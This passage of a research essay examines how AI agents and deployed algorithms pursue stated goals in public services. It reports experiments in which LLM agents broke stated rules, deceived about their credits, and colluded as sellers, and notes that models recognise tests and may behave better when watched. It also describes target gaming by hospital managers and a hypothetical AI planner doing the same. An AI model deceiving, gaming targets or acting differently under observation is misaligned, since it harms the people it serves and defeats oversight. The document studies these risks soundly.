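The allocations were easy to shift. In a second experiment with ten of the models, Shi and colleagues added a passage to the mayor's instructions. Passages that promised rewards for equal distributions or threatened penalties for unequal ones raised fairness by 0.08 on average and cut efficiency by roughly an eighth. Fairness rose most in Claude Sonnet 4, from about 0.5 to about 0.7 under the threat. Appeals to evidence or to fairness as a value had much smaller effects. When Shi and colleagues limited nine models to a single sentence of reasoning, inequality rose in eight of them. They describe this as a further shift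 towards efficiency, but in their detailed figures, efficiency rose in only five of the nine.

A model that shares work more equally after someone threatens to punish inequality is following instructions, which a council would want. But nobody in the experiment had decided how much weight to give equality, so the weight depended on the model's habits and the wording of the prompt. The invented city's choice between the Growth and Mixed tax plans depends on the same kind of weight. A council that asked for fair and efficient taxes would leave that weight to whichever model it had bought. It might then change the weight without noticing, by switching suppliers or asking for shorter answers to save money.

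Chat ability did not predict these results. GPT-5-High came second on a popular ranking of chatbots but last on this one, while DeepSeek-V3-0324 came 25th on the chatbot ranking and first here. All 20 models date from 2025 or earlier, so their order is mostly of historical interest. The members of the town were also software and had no use for a commission, so the experiment can show how a model weighs two stated aims, but not whether people would be outraged by the result.

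### A law that names its victim

Barnett's critics distinguish knowing what is good from acting on it. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) compares the two unusually directly. Rehm let groups of five agents govern a fishery for up to 12 rounds. Fish left in the lake doubled each round, up to a limit. Each agent needed seven fish a round, and any agent that ran out of both fish and savings left the game for good. The agents wrote laws as short computer programs. Software tested each law on a copy of the game and showed the voters the results, and a majority could then enact the law. Rehm used eight models and ran each version of the game 40 times.

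When the lake could supply more than everyone needed, nobody starved in 75 per cent of runs where groups could pass laws, compared with 52.5 per cent where they couldn't. The difference may be due to chance, since it is not statistically significant after Rehm corrects for multiple comparisons. In the harshest version, where the lake shrank until it could feed only four, nobody starved in 2.5 per cent of runs with laws and in no runs without them. The agents could see what would save the group and often drafted laws to remove a member, but they voted those laws down. Of all the proposals that named the member to remove, 1.6 per cent passed.

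Rehm then took one removal law from a game and put slightly different versions of it to fresh voters:

| What the voters saw | Voted for it |
|---|---|
| The law removes a named member now | 8.3% |
| The law removes a member in a later round, with nobody named | 54.7% |
| The law removes a member in a later round, with a note naming who it will be | 32.6% |

Two thirds of the voters mentioned the removal when they gave their reasons, so most of them had understood what the unnamed version involved. Showing the voters the full program lowered support for every version, but the gap between the versions remained.

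In another test, Rehm added one short note to a ballot on removing a single member. When the lake could not feed everyone, agents voted for their own removal 34 per cent of the time with no note, 91 per cent with a note about duty to the community, and 2.5 per cent with a note about self-interest. Support for removing someone else fell by 28 percentage points with a note that removal required a documented violation, public evidence and a prior warning, but by only 10 points with a note that the removed member would die. Throughout, the agents reported an ethical concern on more than 90 per cent of ballots.

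Their stated concern thus hardly varied while their votes swung by almost 90 points, which fits the distinction that Yudkowsky and Soares draw. This support is weaker than it looks, because the ballot asked outright whether the agent had an ethical concern, and an agent gave up nothing by answering yes. An agent may also see a moral problem in removing a member and still reasonably vote for it to save the other four, as people sometimes do. The votes therefore don't prove that the models ignored their own values, but they do show that a model's description of its values would have been a poor guide to its vote.

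The effect of naming the victim is more useful for public institutions, because most public rules resemble the law that named no victim. They take effect later and apply to whoever meets the condition. A language model asked to review the benefits office's savings rule, which names nobody, might approve it and then object if shown the bereaved father's file. Human legislators may well have the same weakness, although Rehm tested none. An office could try showing the AI a few realistic cases with each draft rule, but Rehm's figures suggest that naming the person in a note would recover only about half of the reluctance.

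Conflict also fell when there was more to share. Rehm gave some groups a common treasury of 100 fish, which agents could distribute only by passing a law. Proposals to remove members almost stopped, and in ten of the 40 runs all five agents survived to the end. Letting one agent enact laws without a vote helped less. Those groups avoided starvation in 15 per cent of runs, and the difference from majority rule could be due to chance.

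### Five towns of ten agents

Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence World*, describe the most widely reported experiment of this kind. Their company, Emergence AI, ran five simulated towns for 15 days with no planner. Each town began with ten agents in roles such as engineer, scientist and conflict mediator. Four towns each ran on a different model, and the fifth used all four. Agents could talk, trade, write blog posts and put proposals to a vote at the town hall, where a proposal needed 70 per cent support. They lost energy over time and died if they ran out. The rules banned theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding, but the software still let agents steal, punch and set fire to buildings. The company showed the agents the rules in three places.

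| Model running the town | Crimes | Alive at the end | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 | 58 proposals, 98% of votes in favour |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 | 26 proposals, 27% rejected |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 | 2 proposals, no votes |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0 | A few proposals, mostly approved |
| All four | 352 | 3 | The most votes, close to deadlock |

The survival figures and the Claude town's votes come from Akkil and colleagues. Emergence AI's post *EMERGENCE WORLD* gives the total for the Gemini town and adds that crime was still rising when the run ended. Fortune (2026) reported the Grok town's 183 crimes and its extinction within four days, and Gizmodo reported that everyone in the GPT-5-mini town died within a week, having done little to stay alive. These accounts agree with the company's paper wherever they overlap. The 98 per cent is the share of individual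 votes in favour, not the share of proposals that passed.

Each figure in the table comes from a single run of one town. Emergence AI ran every town several times and found that the numbers varied but the general pattern held. Three of the four models were also their makers' lighter, cheaper versions, so the table is a poor basis for comparing the companies.

The towns show how badly a single measure can describe a society. The Gemini town matched the Claude town on survival despite its 683 crimes, while the GPT-5-mini town had almost no crime but all its agents died. Crime totals also depend on how long the agents survived. Ten agents committing 683 crimes in 15 days is about 4.6 crimes per agent per day. The Grok town's 183 crimes in four days works out at the same rate or higher, and its total is lower only because it soon had no agents left. None of this is divergence, since no system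 was trying to maximise survival or minimise crime. But if a council made either number its AI's goal, a town like one of these could meet that goal despite its crimes or deaths.

Akkil and colleagues take a mixed view of the near-unanimous votes in the Claude town. On their scale, support above 85 per cent suggests that voters are rubber-stamping proposals, but they also think the number of votes points to real engagement. Ten copies of one model are likely to agree because they are the same model. In the mixed town, where the voters came from four companies, support hovered around the level that the researchers associate with deadlock. A benefits office that asked several copies of its AI to check one another's decisions should expect a lot of agreement and should not treat it as independent confirmation.

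In the mixed town, the agents passed a proposal to create a new member called Lux. The town hall recorded the proposal as implemented, but Lux never appeared. The surviving agents spent several days writing a welcome protocol and a letter telling Lux that its arrival changed everything. An institution that relies on its own records can make the same mistake about whether people have received money or medicine, and officials who check only those records will be slow to find out.

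*AI替主人社交一个月，当了147次红娘* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet Huxiu, reports that agents running on Claude stole and used coercion in a town they shared with agents running on other models, although none had committed a crime in the town where every agent ran on Claude. One of them took credits from an arsonist twice, after fires at its home and the library. Akkil and colleagues infer that an agent's behavior depends partly on the agents around it. If that is right, a council can't rely on a model's good conduct in tests where every other agent is a copy of it.

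All the agents were residents, and no human lived under their laws, so the experiment can't show whether a language model in charge of people would violate their values. It is evidence, though, that stating a rule clearly doesn't ensure that a capable language model will keep to it. The agents in the Gemini town saw the ban on theft, violence and arson in three places and broke it hundreds of times.

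### Agents with something to win

A council's AI would usually have a target to meet and might be rewarded for meeting it. Emergence World had a crude version of this incentive. According to Huxiu, residents voted every two days on who had contributed most to the town, and the top three received credits, which agents needed to buy the energy that kept them alive.

Akkil and colleagues looked for wrongdoing that the software did not explicitly prohibit, such as lying, offering credits for votes and spreading false information. A language model flagged suspicious messages, and the researchers kept only the cases they could confirm from the town's accounts, voting records or activity logs. Most of these were deception. An agent might claim to have no credits when the ledger showed a balance. People who apply for means-tested benefits can also hide money, but an official can usually ask for a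 bank statement. If a claimant's AI were dealing with the benefits office's AI, each side would need some way to check the other's claims.

The experiment can't establish whether competition for credits caused the misconduct, because every town had the same incentives and differed only in which model ran the agents. Agents also committed many arsons, although arson earned nobody any credits. To find out whether a target causes misconduct, a researcher has to run the same model with and without the target. Rehm made this comparison on a small scale with his ballots. When he added the note about self-interest, support for removing another member rose by 13 points, and support for the voter's own removal fell by 14. The agents treated others differently when their goals changed, even though the law, the lake and the model were the same.

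Markets provide another test because sellers have an obvious goal, profit. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) discusses experiments in which language-model sellers, told to pursue profit, colluded and divided the market between them without anyone suggesting it. In a further study, only strict enforcement of the rules stopped them. This comes closer to divergence than anything in the five towns, since the sellers met their goal in a way that informed buyers would presumably reject. But the buyers were simulated by a formula, and many of these markets had only two sellers and a fixed way of trading. A council that invites bids from suppliers' agents has reason to watch for collusion, though it could not use these studies to estimate how often collusion would occur.

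More capable models will not necessarily behave better or worse. Rehm cites several studies in which stronger reasoning made models less cooperative. In his own fishery experiment, letting the agents reason at length raised the share of groups that avoided starvation from 2.5 to 27.5 per cent. The groups did this by removing members, so whether they behaved better depends on whether removing members is acceptable.

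### Whether agent societies resemble real ones

Besides simulating survey respondents, researchers build societies of language-model agents to stand in for human ones. Li and Tao (2026), in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation*, think this use is premature. They argue that an agent that talks convincingly like a pensioner may not make the decisions a pensioner would. Developers mostly judge such agents by whether their conversation is believable, which is a poor test of whether they decide as people would.

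Their other objection is that societies depend on more than conversation. Voting rules, enforcement and what people get to see can matter more than what the agents say to one another, and programmers often settle these details without much thought. In the mixed town, for example, Huxiu reports that residents voted by four to one to expel a persistent arsonist and her partner, and that the partner voted in favour. With five voters and a threshold of 70 per cent, the motion needed four votes, so the partner's vote was decisive. Under a simple majority, the motion would have passed without her. Under a threshold of 85 per cent, both would have stayed, and the fires would presumably have continued. Any lessons about crime and punishment drawn from that town would therefore partly reflect the threshold Emergence AI had set.

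How common are such problems? *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), in a version from September 2026, reviews 576 simulations from 350 papers. The reviewers set six requirements:

- The agents differ from one another.
- They respond to what other agents actually do.
- They keep a memory that changes over time.
- The instructions don't dictate the result.
- The agents can't tell what the experiment is testing.
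- The researchers compare the results with data from real societies.

At least 91 per cent of the studies failed one of these requirements, and only 14 studies met all six. About half of the prompts contained constraints that settled the outcome in advance, such as orders to show the bias the researchers hoped to observe. The reviewers also gave the instructions to six recent models and asked what the experiment was about, and the models were right 65.2 per cent of the time. When the reviewers reran five well-known experiments under their own rules, the reported effects often vanished or reversed.

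An earlier check of 39 papers, using older models, found a recognition rate of 50.8 per cent. The reviewers take the increase as a sign that the problem gets worse as models improve, but the two figures cover different sets of papers, so some of the increase may have another cause.

Recognition also varied widely by type of experiment. In studies of shared resources, like Rehm's fishery, most of the models could usually work out the purpose, and it stayed hidden in only about one study in ten. In open-ended societies, like the five towns, it stayed hidden in nearly nine in ten. But none of the open-ended societies met the requirement to compare results with real human data, so their agents may behave naturally without anyone knowing whether people would behave the same way.

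The review addresses claims about human society, and its criticisms are less damaging to experiments in which the AI itself is the subject. Telling a simulated mayor to be fair would spoil a study of how human mayors behave, but a council would give a real AI the same instruction, so it is not a flaw in the welfare leaderboard. Both kinds of study are less reliable if the model recognises the test. A model that detects a test of its fairness may allocate work more fairly than it would with a real budget. The mayor's instructions promised a running measure of inequality, which was a fairly clear hint that fairness was being tested.

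Lee and colleagues go further and want researchers to study agent societies as a subject in their own right, not as models of something else. They propose four requirements for a real agent society. Its members must have their own objectives, live under common rules, make their own decisions and be numerous enough to produce patterns that nobody could predict from individuals. They find that no existing system meets all four, and a town of ten would be too small to qualify.

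Societies of language-model agents could affect public services even if they don't resemble human societies. Lee and colleagues mention agents that book appointments for their users. If the people with the best agents took most of the slots at a clinic, everyone else would wait longer, whether or not humans would have behaved the same way. Lee and colleagues suggest that whoever runs the booking system could limit how many slots an agent may take, or give some patients priority. If patients were prioritized, the clinic would have to decide which ones should come first.

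## Measurements of deployed algorithms and numerical targets

Health services already use software to decide which patients get priority, and people gain or lose years of life as a result. For a few of these systems, researchers have measured both how well the software met its goal and what happened to something else people value.

### Patients ranked by what they will cost

American hospitals and insurers run care management programmes, which give very sick patients dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are limited, so software predicts who will need the most care. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one of the most widely used prediction algorithms. They had records from 2013 to 2015 for 43,539 white and 6,079 Black patients at a large teaching hospital, and could see the algorithm's inputs, scores and goal, which companies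 usually keep secret. Patients who scored in the top 3 per cent qualified for the programme automatically. If a patient scored in the top 45 per cent, the software prompted their doctor to consider enrolling them.

The algorithm's explicit goal was to predict what each patient's care would cost over the next year, as a proxy for how much care they would need. It did this about equally well for both groups:

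| | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Actual yearly cost, at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Actual yearly cost, in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Active chronic illnesses, at the score for automatic entry | 4.8 | 3.8 |

The algorithm did not use race, but Black patients had to be sicker than white patients to get the same score. Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of illnesses, because they received less care. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty makes it harder to reach a clinic, even for insured patients, and that distrust and discrimination also reduce the care Black patients receive. Of the patients who qualified automatically, 17.7 per cent were Black. If the hospital had replaced healthier white patients with sicker Black patients until those at the cut-off were equally ill, 46.5 per cent would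 have been Black.

The researchers then trained three new algorithms on the hospital's own data, each with a different goal. The table describes the 3 per cent of patients whom each one scored highest:

| What the algorithm predicted | Their share of all costs | Their share of all chronic illnesses | Black patients among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Cost of emergencies and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
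| Number of active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients, and the main drawback was that it predicted spending less accurately. Doctors had made much less difference. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2 per cent were Black, whereas the share would have been 18.3 per cent if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores. Choosing the patients with the most predicted illnesses at each score would have raised the share to 26.9 per cent.

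Obermeyer and colleagues accept that the manufacturer had a reasonable case for predicting cost, since the programme was partly meant to save money. But they point out that such programmes work mainly by preventing emergencies and increase some other kinds of spending. Counting illnesses is also only a proxy for need, because it gives every illness the same weight. However, the Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes and kidney function than white patients with the same score, so the way the researchers counted illnesses does not fully explain the gap.

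This case comes close to divergence. The algorithm predicted cost accurately, and the manufacturer agreed to work on a different goal once it saw the results. But the researchers compared the algorithm only with other algorithms and with doctors who had already seen its scores, so they couldn't tell whether Black patients would have done better if doctors had chosen patients without it. Health was also hardly a tacit value, since everyone involved wanted to find the sickest patients. The industry used cost because insurers already had the figures.

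The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and found the same problem. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses in total than white patients with the same scores. Adding predicted health to the goal reduced this excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758.

These scores are more than a decade old, and it is hard to tell how many health systems still rank patients by predicted cost. In *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias* (2023), an American insurer reported using algorithms in almost every part of its business, including care management. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* had already advised developers to check whether the outcome they predict is a suitable proxy for patients' needs. In 2024, *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* reported that there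 was still no agreed quantitative method for routinely checking deployed models for bias.

### Tweets ranked by engagement

Twitter (now X) chose which posts to show people by predicting which ones they would engage with, for instance by replying or lingering for two minutes. In the company's own experiments, people spent more time on the site with this ranking than with posts in date order, so the algorithm met its goal. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, asked whether people wanted to see the posts it chose.

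In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users. A browser extension recorded the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed. Users then rated all the tweets in random order. The table shows how the algorithm's choices differed from the date-order ones, in standard deviations:

| | All tweets | Political tweets |
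|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Whether the reader wanted to see such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

If the ratings followed a bell curve, a gap of 0.47 would mean that a typical tweet chosen by the algorithm was angrier than about 68 per cent of the tweets shown in date order. The algorithm also chose tweets that were more partisan and more hostile to political opponents, and readers felt worse about their opponents after reading them.

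The tweets the algorithm chose made readers slightly happier as well as angrier. Overall, users said they wanted to see these tweets slightly more than those shown in date order, but this was not true of political tweets.

The tweets shown in date order came from accounts that users had chosen to follow, and they were calmer than the ones the algorithm selected, so users' choice of accounts does not by itself explain the anger in their feeds. It is less clear whether the ratings can be trusted. Someone who lingers over an angry tweet and then tells a researcher she doesn't want to see more like it may be giving her considered view, or just the more respectable answer.

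Milli and colleagues also tested a different goal by building each person a feed of the ten tweets they most wanted to see, out of the 20 or so they had rated. These feeds were less angry and less partisan, mainly because they dropped tweets from the other political side. If a left-wing user rejects two tweets that insult the left and welcomes two that insult the right, a feed based on her ratings contains half as many insults, all aimed at the right.

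Ranking by what people said they wanted therefore solved one problem and may have made another worse. The survey asked about one tweet at a time, so no user had to decide whether she wanted to hear less from people she disagreed with. A council that asked residents to rate each change to their street separately could also miss what they thought of all the changes together. Milli and colleagues found that breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets greatly reduced the hostility without giving people more tweets from their own side, but this worked because the researchers had already noticed the problem.

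The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and the survey measured their reactions to single tweets. In longer experiments on Facebook and Instagram, other researchers found that the ranking had no significant effect on users' hostility towards their political opponents. Milli and colleagues report that platforms still rank mainly by engagement, because they seldom know what users would say they want.

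### A liver score that counts only five years

In 2018 NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that allocates donated organs in the United Kingdom, began to match many livers to patients by a national formula. *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, by Allen, Taylor and colleagues, explains that livers previously went to transplant centres by region, and each centre chose patients by estimated need. According to the agency's *National Liver Offering Scheme*, the new system was expected to increase the years of life gained from donated livers and reduce deaths on the waiting list.

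Each time a liver becomes available, the formula gives most patients on the list a transplant benefit score. As NHS Blood and Transplant defines it, the score is

(expected survival over five years with this liver) − (expected survival over five years on the waiting list)

Suppose a 30-year-old woman would live for two and a half years without a liver transplant and 35 years with one, and a 65-year-old man would live for nine months without one and 12 years with one. The transplant would give her 32.5 extra years and him about 11. But the formula counts only the first five years, so she scores 2.5 years, he scores 4.25, and he gets the liver.

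The same thing happens with real patients' records. Applied to 1,808 people assessed for transplants in Edinburgh between 2002 and 2023, the formula gave these median results:

| | Aged 25 to 49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Days alive without a transplant | 861 | 263 |
| Days alive with one, out of 1,826 | 1,573 | 1,599 |
| Transplant benefit score, in days | 706 | 1,317 |

The five-year limit cannot be the whole explanation. Under this formula, a young patient who would die within a month without a transplant has nearly five years to gain and should score as highly as anyone. Yet Narayanan, Wang and colleagues argue in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that some younger patients seem unable to get a liver however ill they are. If so, the formula must also overestimate how long they would survive without one. The younger and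 older patients in Edinburgh were equally ill by standard measures, but the formula's predicted survival on the waiting list was more than three times as long for the younger ones.

Some of that difference may be real, since older people may die sooner from the same illness. But the waiting-list records may also be biased. For example, if the sickest young patients used to get livers quickly, the records would contain few of the deaths that would have followed without a transplant. Attia, Rowe and colleagues (2023), in *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, also raised concerns about transparency, arguing that patients and clinicians should be able to understand how such decisions are made.

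In 2023 the BBC reported that younger patients were waiting 156 days longer on average than patients over 60. TechInformed's summary of the report said the formula favours people likely to die soon, who tend to be older. According to agediscrimination.info, officials replied that they have to make tough choices to save as many lives as possible. Some evidence supported them, since short-term deaths on the waiting list fell under the new system and death rates became similar across age groups. The system made progress on one of its two aims, but its formula ignored most of the years that were meant to count towards the other.

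Part of the dispute is therefore about a gap in the formula. PSC Support's *Public NLOS Review Joint Patient Response* (2025), written for a group of patient organisations, attributes the five-year limit to a lack of longer-term data when the scheme began, and asks officials to consider giving later years more weight. But more data won't settle whether a young person's 30 years should come before an old person's ten. Visitors to the Moral Machine website mostly chose to save the young, while a German government commission rejected any distinction by age. While there are too few livers, any rule will disadvantage some patients, as the earlier rules did.

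Officials have revised the scheme slowly. Their attempt to update the formula produced what NHS Blood and Transplant calls "unexpected results", and in spring 2021 they agreed to change the years of patient data behind its baseline. The updated estimates took effect in October 2022. A formal review followed, and in late 2025 NHS Blood and Transplant was still working on the changes the review required.

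Officials also made an exception for people whose chronic liver disease suddenly becomes critical. These patients had rarely been considered for transplants because they became too ill or died before a suitable liver appeared. The British Liver Trust reports that 52 of them, aged 39 to 52, joined the list in a pilot scheme. Of the 42 who received a liver, 77 per cent were alive a year later. All ten who did not receive one died within 13 days. Those ten may already have been sicker, but the results suggest that many of these patients had a great deal to gain from a transplant.

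### Hospital managers with a target

Public bodies had trouble with numerical goals long before they used algorithms. In 2001 the British government began publishing a yearly star rating for each part of the health service in England, based on about 50 kinds of targets. A few targets, mainly for waiting times, counted most, and managers who missed them could lose their jobs. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, call this system "targets and terror".

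Official figures show that waiting times in England fell under the star ratings. In 2002, 23 per cent of patients spent more than four hours in emergency departments. By the spring of 2004, 5.3 per cent did, although more people were coming in. Before the ratings, some ambulance services reached only 40 per cent of life-threatening calls within eight minutes, but by 2003 the worst service reached nearly 70 per cent. In Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, which did not use star ratings, between 10 and 22 per cent of people on waiting lists for hospital treatment in March 2003 had waited more than a year, compared with almost nobody in England.

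Some of this progress was only in the reported figures. A third of ambulance services had "corrected" their response times, and recorded a suspicious number of arrivals at just under eight minutes. Hospitals that had to find emergency patients a bed within 12 hours put trolleys in hallways and called them beds. Others made patients wait in ambulances outside until staff were sure they could see them within four hours. Officially, 96 per cent of emergency patients got through within four hours in 2004/05, but only 77 per cent of patients in a survey said they had. Patients may misremember how long they waited, or start counting earlier than the hospital does. But the survey figure had risen from 69 per cent two years before, so some of the improvement was probably real.

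Managers could also meet a target without falsifying figures and still do harm. One hospital had a target for new eye patients but none for follow-up appointments, so it cancelled or delayed the follow-ups. Over two years, at least 25 patients lost their sight as a result. There were also strong allegations that some ambulance services had moved their depots from the countryside into towns, where they could reach more people within eight minutes. Such a move would improve the figures but make people in villages wait longer.

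These cases are good examples of divergence, provided the eye clinic's patients and the villagers knew what was happening and why. The cancelled appointments also match the theorem on omitted attributes, because new and returning patients competed for the same doctors and only new patients counted toward the target.

Bevan and Hood found signs of gaming in 7 to 33 per cent of the organisations covered by the checks they reviewed. They couldn't tell how much of the overall improvement was genuine because nobody had systematically audited the figures. They also warned that gaming can spread, because honest managers learn that reporting bad results hurts them.

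Later research supports the emergency target more strongly than this record suggests. From 2004, according to NBER's *The Effect of Wait Time Targets in Emergency Departments*, hospitals had to discharge, admit or transfer 98 per cent of patients within four hours, later 95 per cent. A hospital could improve its figures by moving a patient out at 3 hours 55 minutes instead of 4 hours 10, but not by cutting another patient's wait from ten hours to five. Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2023), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, used the cluster of patients who left just before four hours to estimate what would have happened without the target. The policy shortened affected patients' stays by 21 minutes, led doctors to treat them more intensively and admit more of them, and reduced deaths by 14 per cent.

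Bevan and Hood had counted that cluster as a sign of gaming. Doctors were clearly reacting to the clock as well as to patients' needs, but most patients seem to have been better off for it. Deaths fell most among the groups whose waits fell most, so Gruber and colleagues think shorter waits saved lives and extra admissions did not. They caution in a VoxEU article that this comparison does not prove what caused the fall. Scimex's *When emergency department wait times exceed 5 hours, more people die* reports a separate analysis of five million admissions from 2016 to 2018, which found higher death rates among patients who had waited more than five hours. Sicker patients may wait longer, so delay may not explain all of that difference.

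A crude target can distort decisions and still save lives, but it can't add doctors or beds. In 2017 Medical Xpress quoted defenders of the target who thought it had probably reduced deaths, but the health service had not met it since 2015, as demand grew and hospitals filled up.

### What a machine would change

The English targets caused harm without any AI. A council that gives an AI a target might make this existing problem worse or easier to fix, and the four systems give some evidence about which.

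An AI's speed matters most when it has to search among options. Managers took time to find that moving a depot would improve their figures. An AI planner could test every possible depot location overnight and choose the one with the best figures, even if it served villages worst. The liver formula and the hospital risk score can't search this way, because they only rank the patients they are given.

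Running many services with one AI would spread its mistakes more widely but also make them easier to correct. About two thirds of ambulance services apparently didn't alter their times, so callers in those areas could still rely on the figures. If one AI dispatched every ambulance in the country and learned to exploit the eight-minute target, every area would be affected. But changing the goal of one piece of software removed 84 per cent of the measured bias across 3.7 million patients. The star ratings covered about 600 organisations, and no minister could have changed how all their managers behaved with a single edit.

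Software is also easier to examine because it is consistent. Obermeyer and colleagues could run algorithms with different goals on the same patients and compare the results, whereas nobody can repeat 2003 with different targets for hospital managers. But outsiders can examine an algorithm only if they have access to it, and Obermeyer and colleagues needed a rare set of records to find out what the risk score was doing.

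Some people working under the English targets refused to go along with a bad goal, but many did not. One London hospital had twice reported its own poor results in heart and lung transplants and voluntarily suspended the programme, while staff elsewhere cancelled the eye appointments. The doctors who saw the risk scores could depart from them, but hardly changed the racial balance of the programme that used the scores. They saw one patient at a time, and no single file would have shown them the racial bias. Keeping a human in charge of the final decision may therefore protect people from an obviously absurd result, like the bereaved father's lost benefits, but not from a bias that is visible only across thousands of cases.

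The three algorithms show what a badly chosen proxy does to real patients and users, but none of them planned anything or could falsify records. The hospital managers may be a better guide to a system that can look for new ways to raise its score, because they were clever, had a stake in the number, and could act to improve it. Most of them also cared about patients, which presumably limited what they were willing to do.

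Researchers looked at race, anger and age because people were already worried about them. The eye patients came to light because hospital staff filled in an incident form for each one, although no target required it and the forms made their employer look bad. An AI that took over the appointments could have cancelled the same follow-ups, and there would have been no incident forms unless someone had told it to record what happened to those patients.

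## Case reports from schools, welfare and government

Parents in Boston forced officials to withdraw a software-optimised school timetable about two weeks after the city published it, before any child had to get up earlier.

### Boston's timetable for 125 schools

In 2017 most of Boston's public schools started at about 7:30, 8:30 or 9:30, so that one bus could serve up to three schools each morning. The district set these times in 1990 and promised to rotate them every five years, but never did. About three quarters of high school students started before 8 a.m., though American paediatricians recommend 8:30 or later for teenagers. A third of elementary pupils finished after 4 p.m., and some walked home in the dark.

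Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin (2019), in *From School Buses to Start Times*, describe the two tools they built at MIT for the district. One planned bus routes for a given timetable, and its routes needed 530 buses where hand-drawn routes had needed 650. The district took only 50 buses off the road in the first year, which saved almost $5 million and left the average ride at about 23 minutes.

The other tool chose the start times. After talking to families and staff, the district had settled on four goals, which it wanted to pursue fairly: start more high school students after 8, let fewer young children out after 4, favour schools with many special-needs pupils, and save money on buses to spend in classrooms. The team turned each goal into penalties. For example, a high school starting at 7:30 carried a high penalty, as did any pair of schools whose times stopped them from sharing a bus.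 The tool added up the penalties, using weights that officials could change. It then picked a few schools at random, found the best times for them while holding the rest fixed, and repeated this until the total stopped falling.

The plan the district chose did very well on these goals. The share of secondary pupils starting after 8 a.m. would have risen from 27 per cent to over 94 per cent, and the share of elementary pupils leaving after 4 p.m. would have fallen from 33 per cent to 15 per cent. The Regulatory Review's *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* reports that about 54 per cent of pupils in every major ethnic group would have started between 8 and 9 a.m., the hour parents liked best. Under the old timetable, 39 per cent of white pupils started in that hour, and they were the only group for whom it was the most common slot. The plan would have saved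 an estimated $12 million to $18 million a year.

On 6 December 2017 the school committee unanimously approved the policy behind the plan, and the district published the new times the next day. According to the December 2017 news report *5 questions about Boston's plan to change school start times, answered*, 84 per cent of schools would have changed their times, including 17 elementary schools that would have moved by two hours or more. Some children who had started at 9:30 would have started at 7:15. Nearly 9,000 people signed a petition, about 200 opponents went to a committee meeting, and five city councillors asked the district to reconsider. On 22 December the district dropped the timetable. It kept the bus-routing tool, and Route Fifty's *How One City Saved $5 Million by Routing School Buses* (2019) describes how human planners adjusted the tool's routes after talking to drivers, principals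 and parents.

### What the consultation didn't show families

Boston Public Schools held 17 meetings and counted survey responses from the parents of about 7,500 students and from about 2,100 staff. Respondents scored every start time between 7:00 and 9:30 from 1 to 7. On average they liked 8:00 to 8:30 best, but they disagreed widely, even within one school. Bertsimas and colleagues calculated that raising average satisfaction by one point could take dozens of extra buses, so the district stopped trying to maximise satisfaction and optimised the broader goals instead.

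The survey asked parents to rate each start time separately. A mother whose son started at 9:30 could give 7:30 a low score, but she couldn't say whether she minded the early hour or the disruption of changing to it, or how much of either she would accept so that teenagers could sleep. Critics wrote in the Bay State Banner, a local newspaper, that officials had asked parents about later starts for high schools but not about earlier starts for elementary schools. The Boston Globe's *Computers can solve your problem. You may not like the answer* (2018) likewise reports that few parents understood that later high school starts would lead to earlier elementary school starts.

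Families therefore first learned what the plan meant for their own school a day after the vote. According to The Regulatory Review, they were never able to try out the model during the consultation to see the trade-offs of a different choice. Schools with many disadvantaged pupils were also the least represented in the survey, though their families already had the worst school times.

### Why the parents revolted

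One explanation is that the goals left out something nearly everyone cares about, which is being able to keep a settled routine. None of the four goals counted how far a school's start time moved. Suppose one bus serves a high school and two elementary schools, Ash and Birch, and any elementary school that starts at 9:30 finishes after 4. Two timetables achieve both a later high school and earlier finishes:

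| | High school | Ash | Birch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 7:30 | 8:30 | 9:30 |
| Plan A | 9:30 | 8:30 | 7:30 |
| Plan B | 9:30 | 7:30 | 8:30 |

The two plans score the same on those goals, so a planner with no other goals would have no reason to prefer either. But under Plan A the children at Birch start two hours earlier, while under Plan B no young child's start time changes by more than an hour. A one-hour limit on changes at elementary schools would rule out Plan A without lowering the score. Michelle Wu, then president of the city council, asked for a one-hour limit on changes at every school. Across 125 schools, that limit would probably have meant doing less well on other goals, and in The Regulatory Review's view, more stability would have meant less equity.

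The MIT team's technical appendix, though, lists limiting change among the objectives the team explored with the district, and shows how to put it in the formula. The district still chose goals that didn't include stability. The survey had given officials little idea of how much weight families would put on it. The omission is therefore only partly the kind that the worry about tacit values describes.

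The protesters may also simply have been the people who lost out. In *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI*, Ito recalls signing an article against the plan, then changing his mind a month later when the MIT team showed him a photograph of the protest. Nearly everyone in the photograph was white, though only about 15 per cent of families in the school system are. Ito thinks most people would have accepted the plan if they had understood its aims, but he doubts privileged families would have given up their good start times voluntarily.

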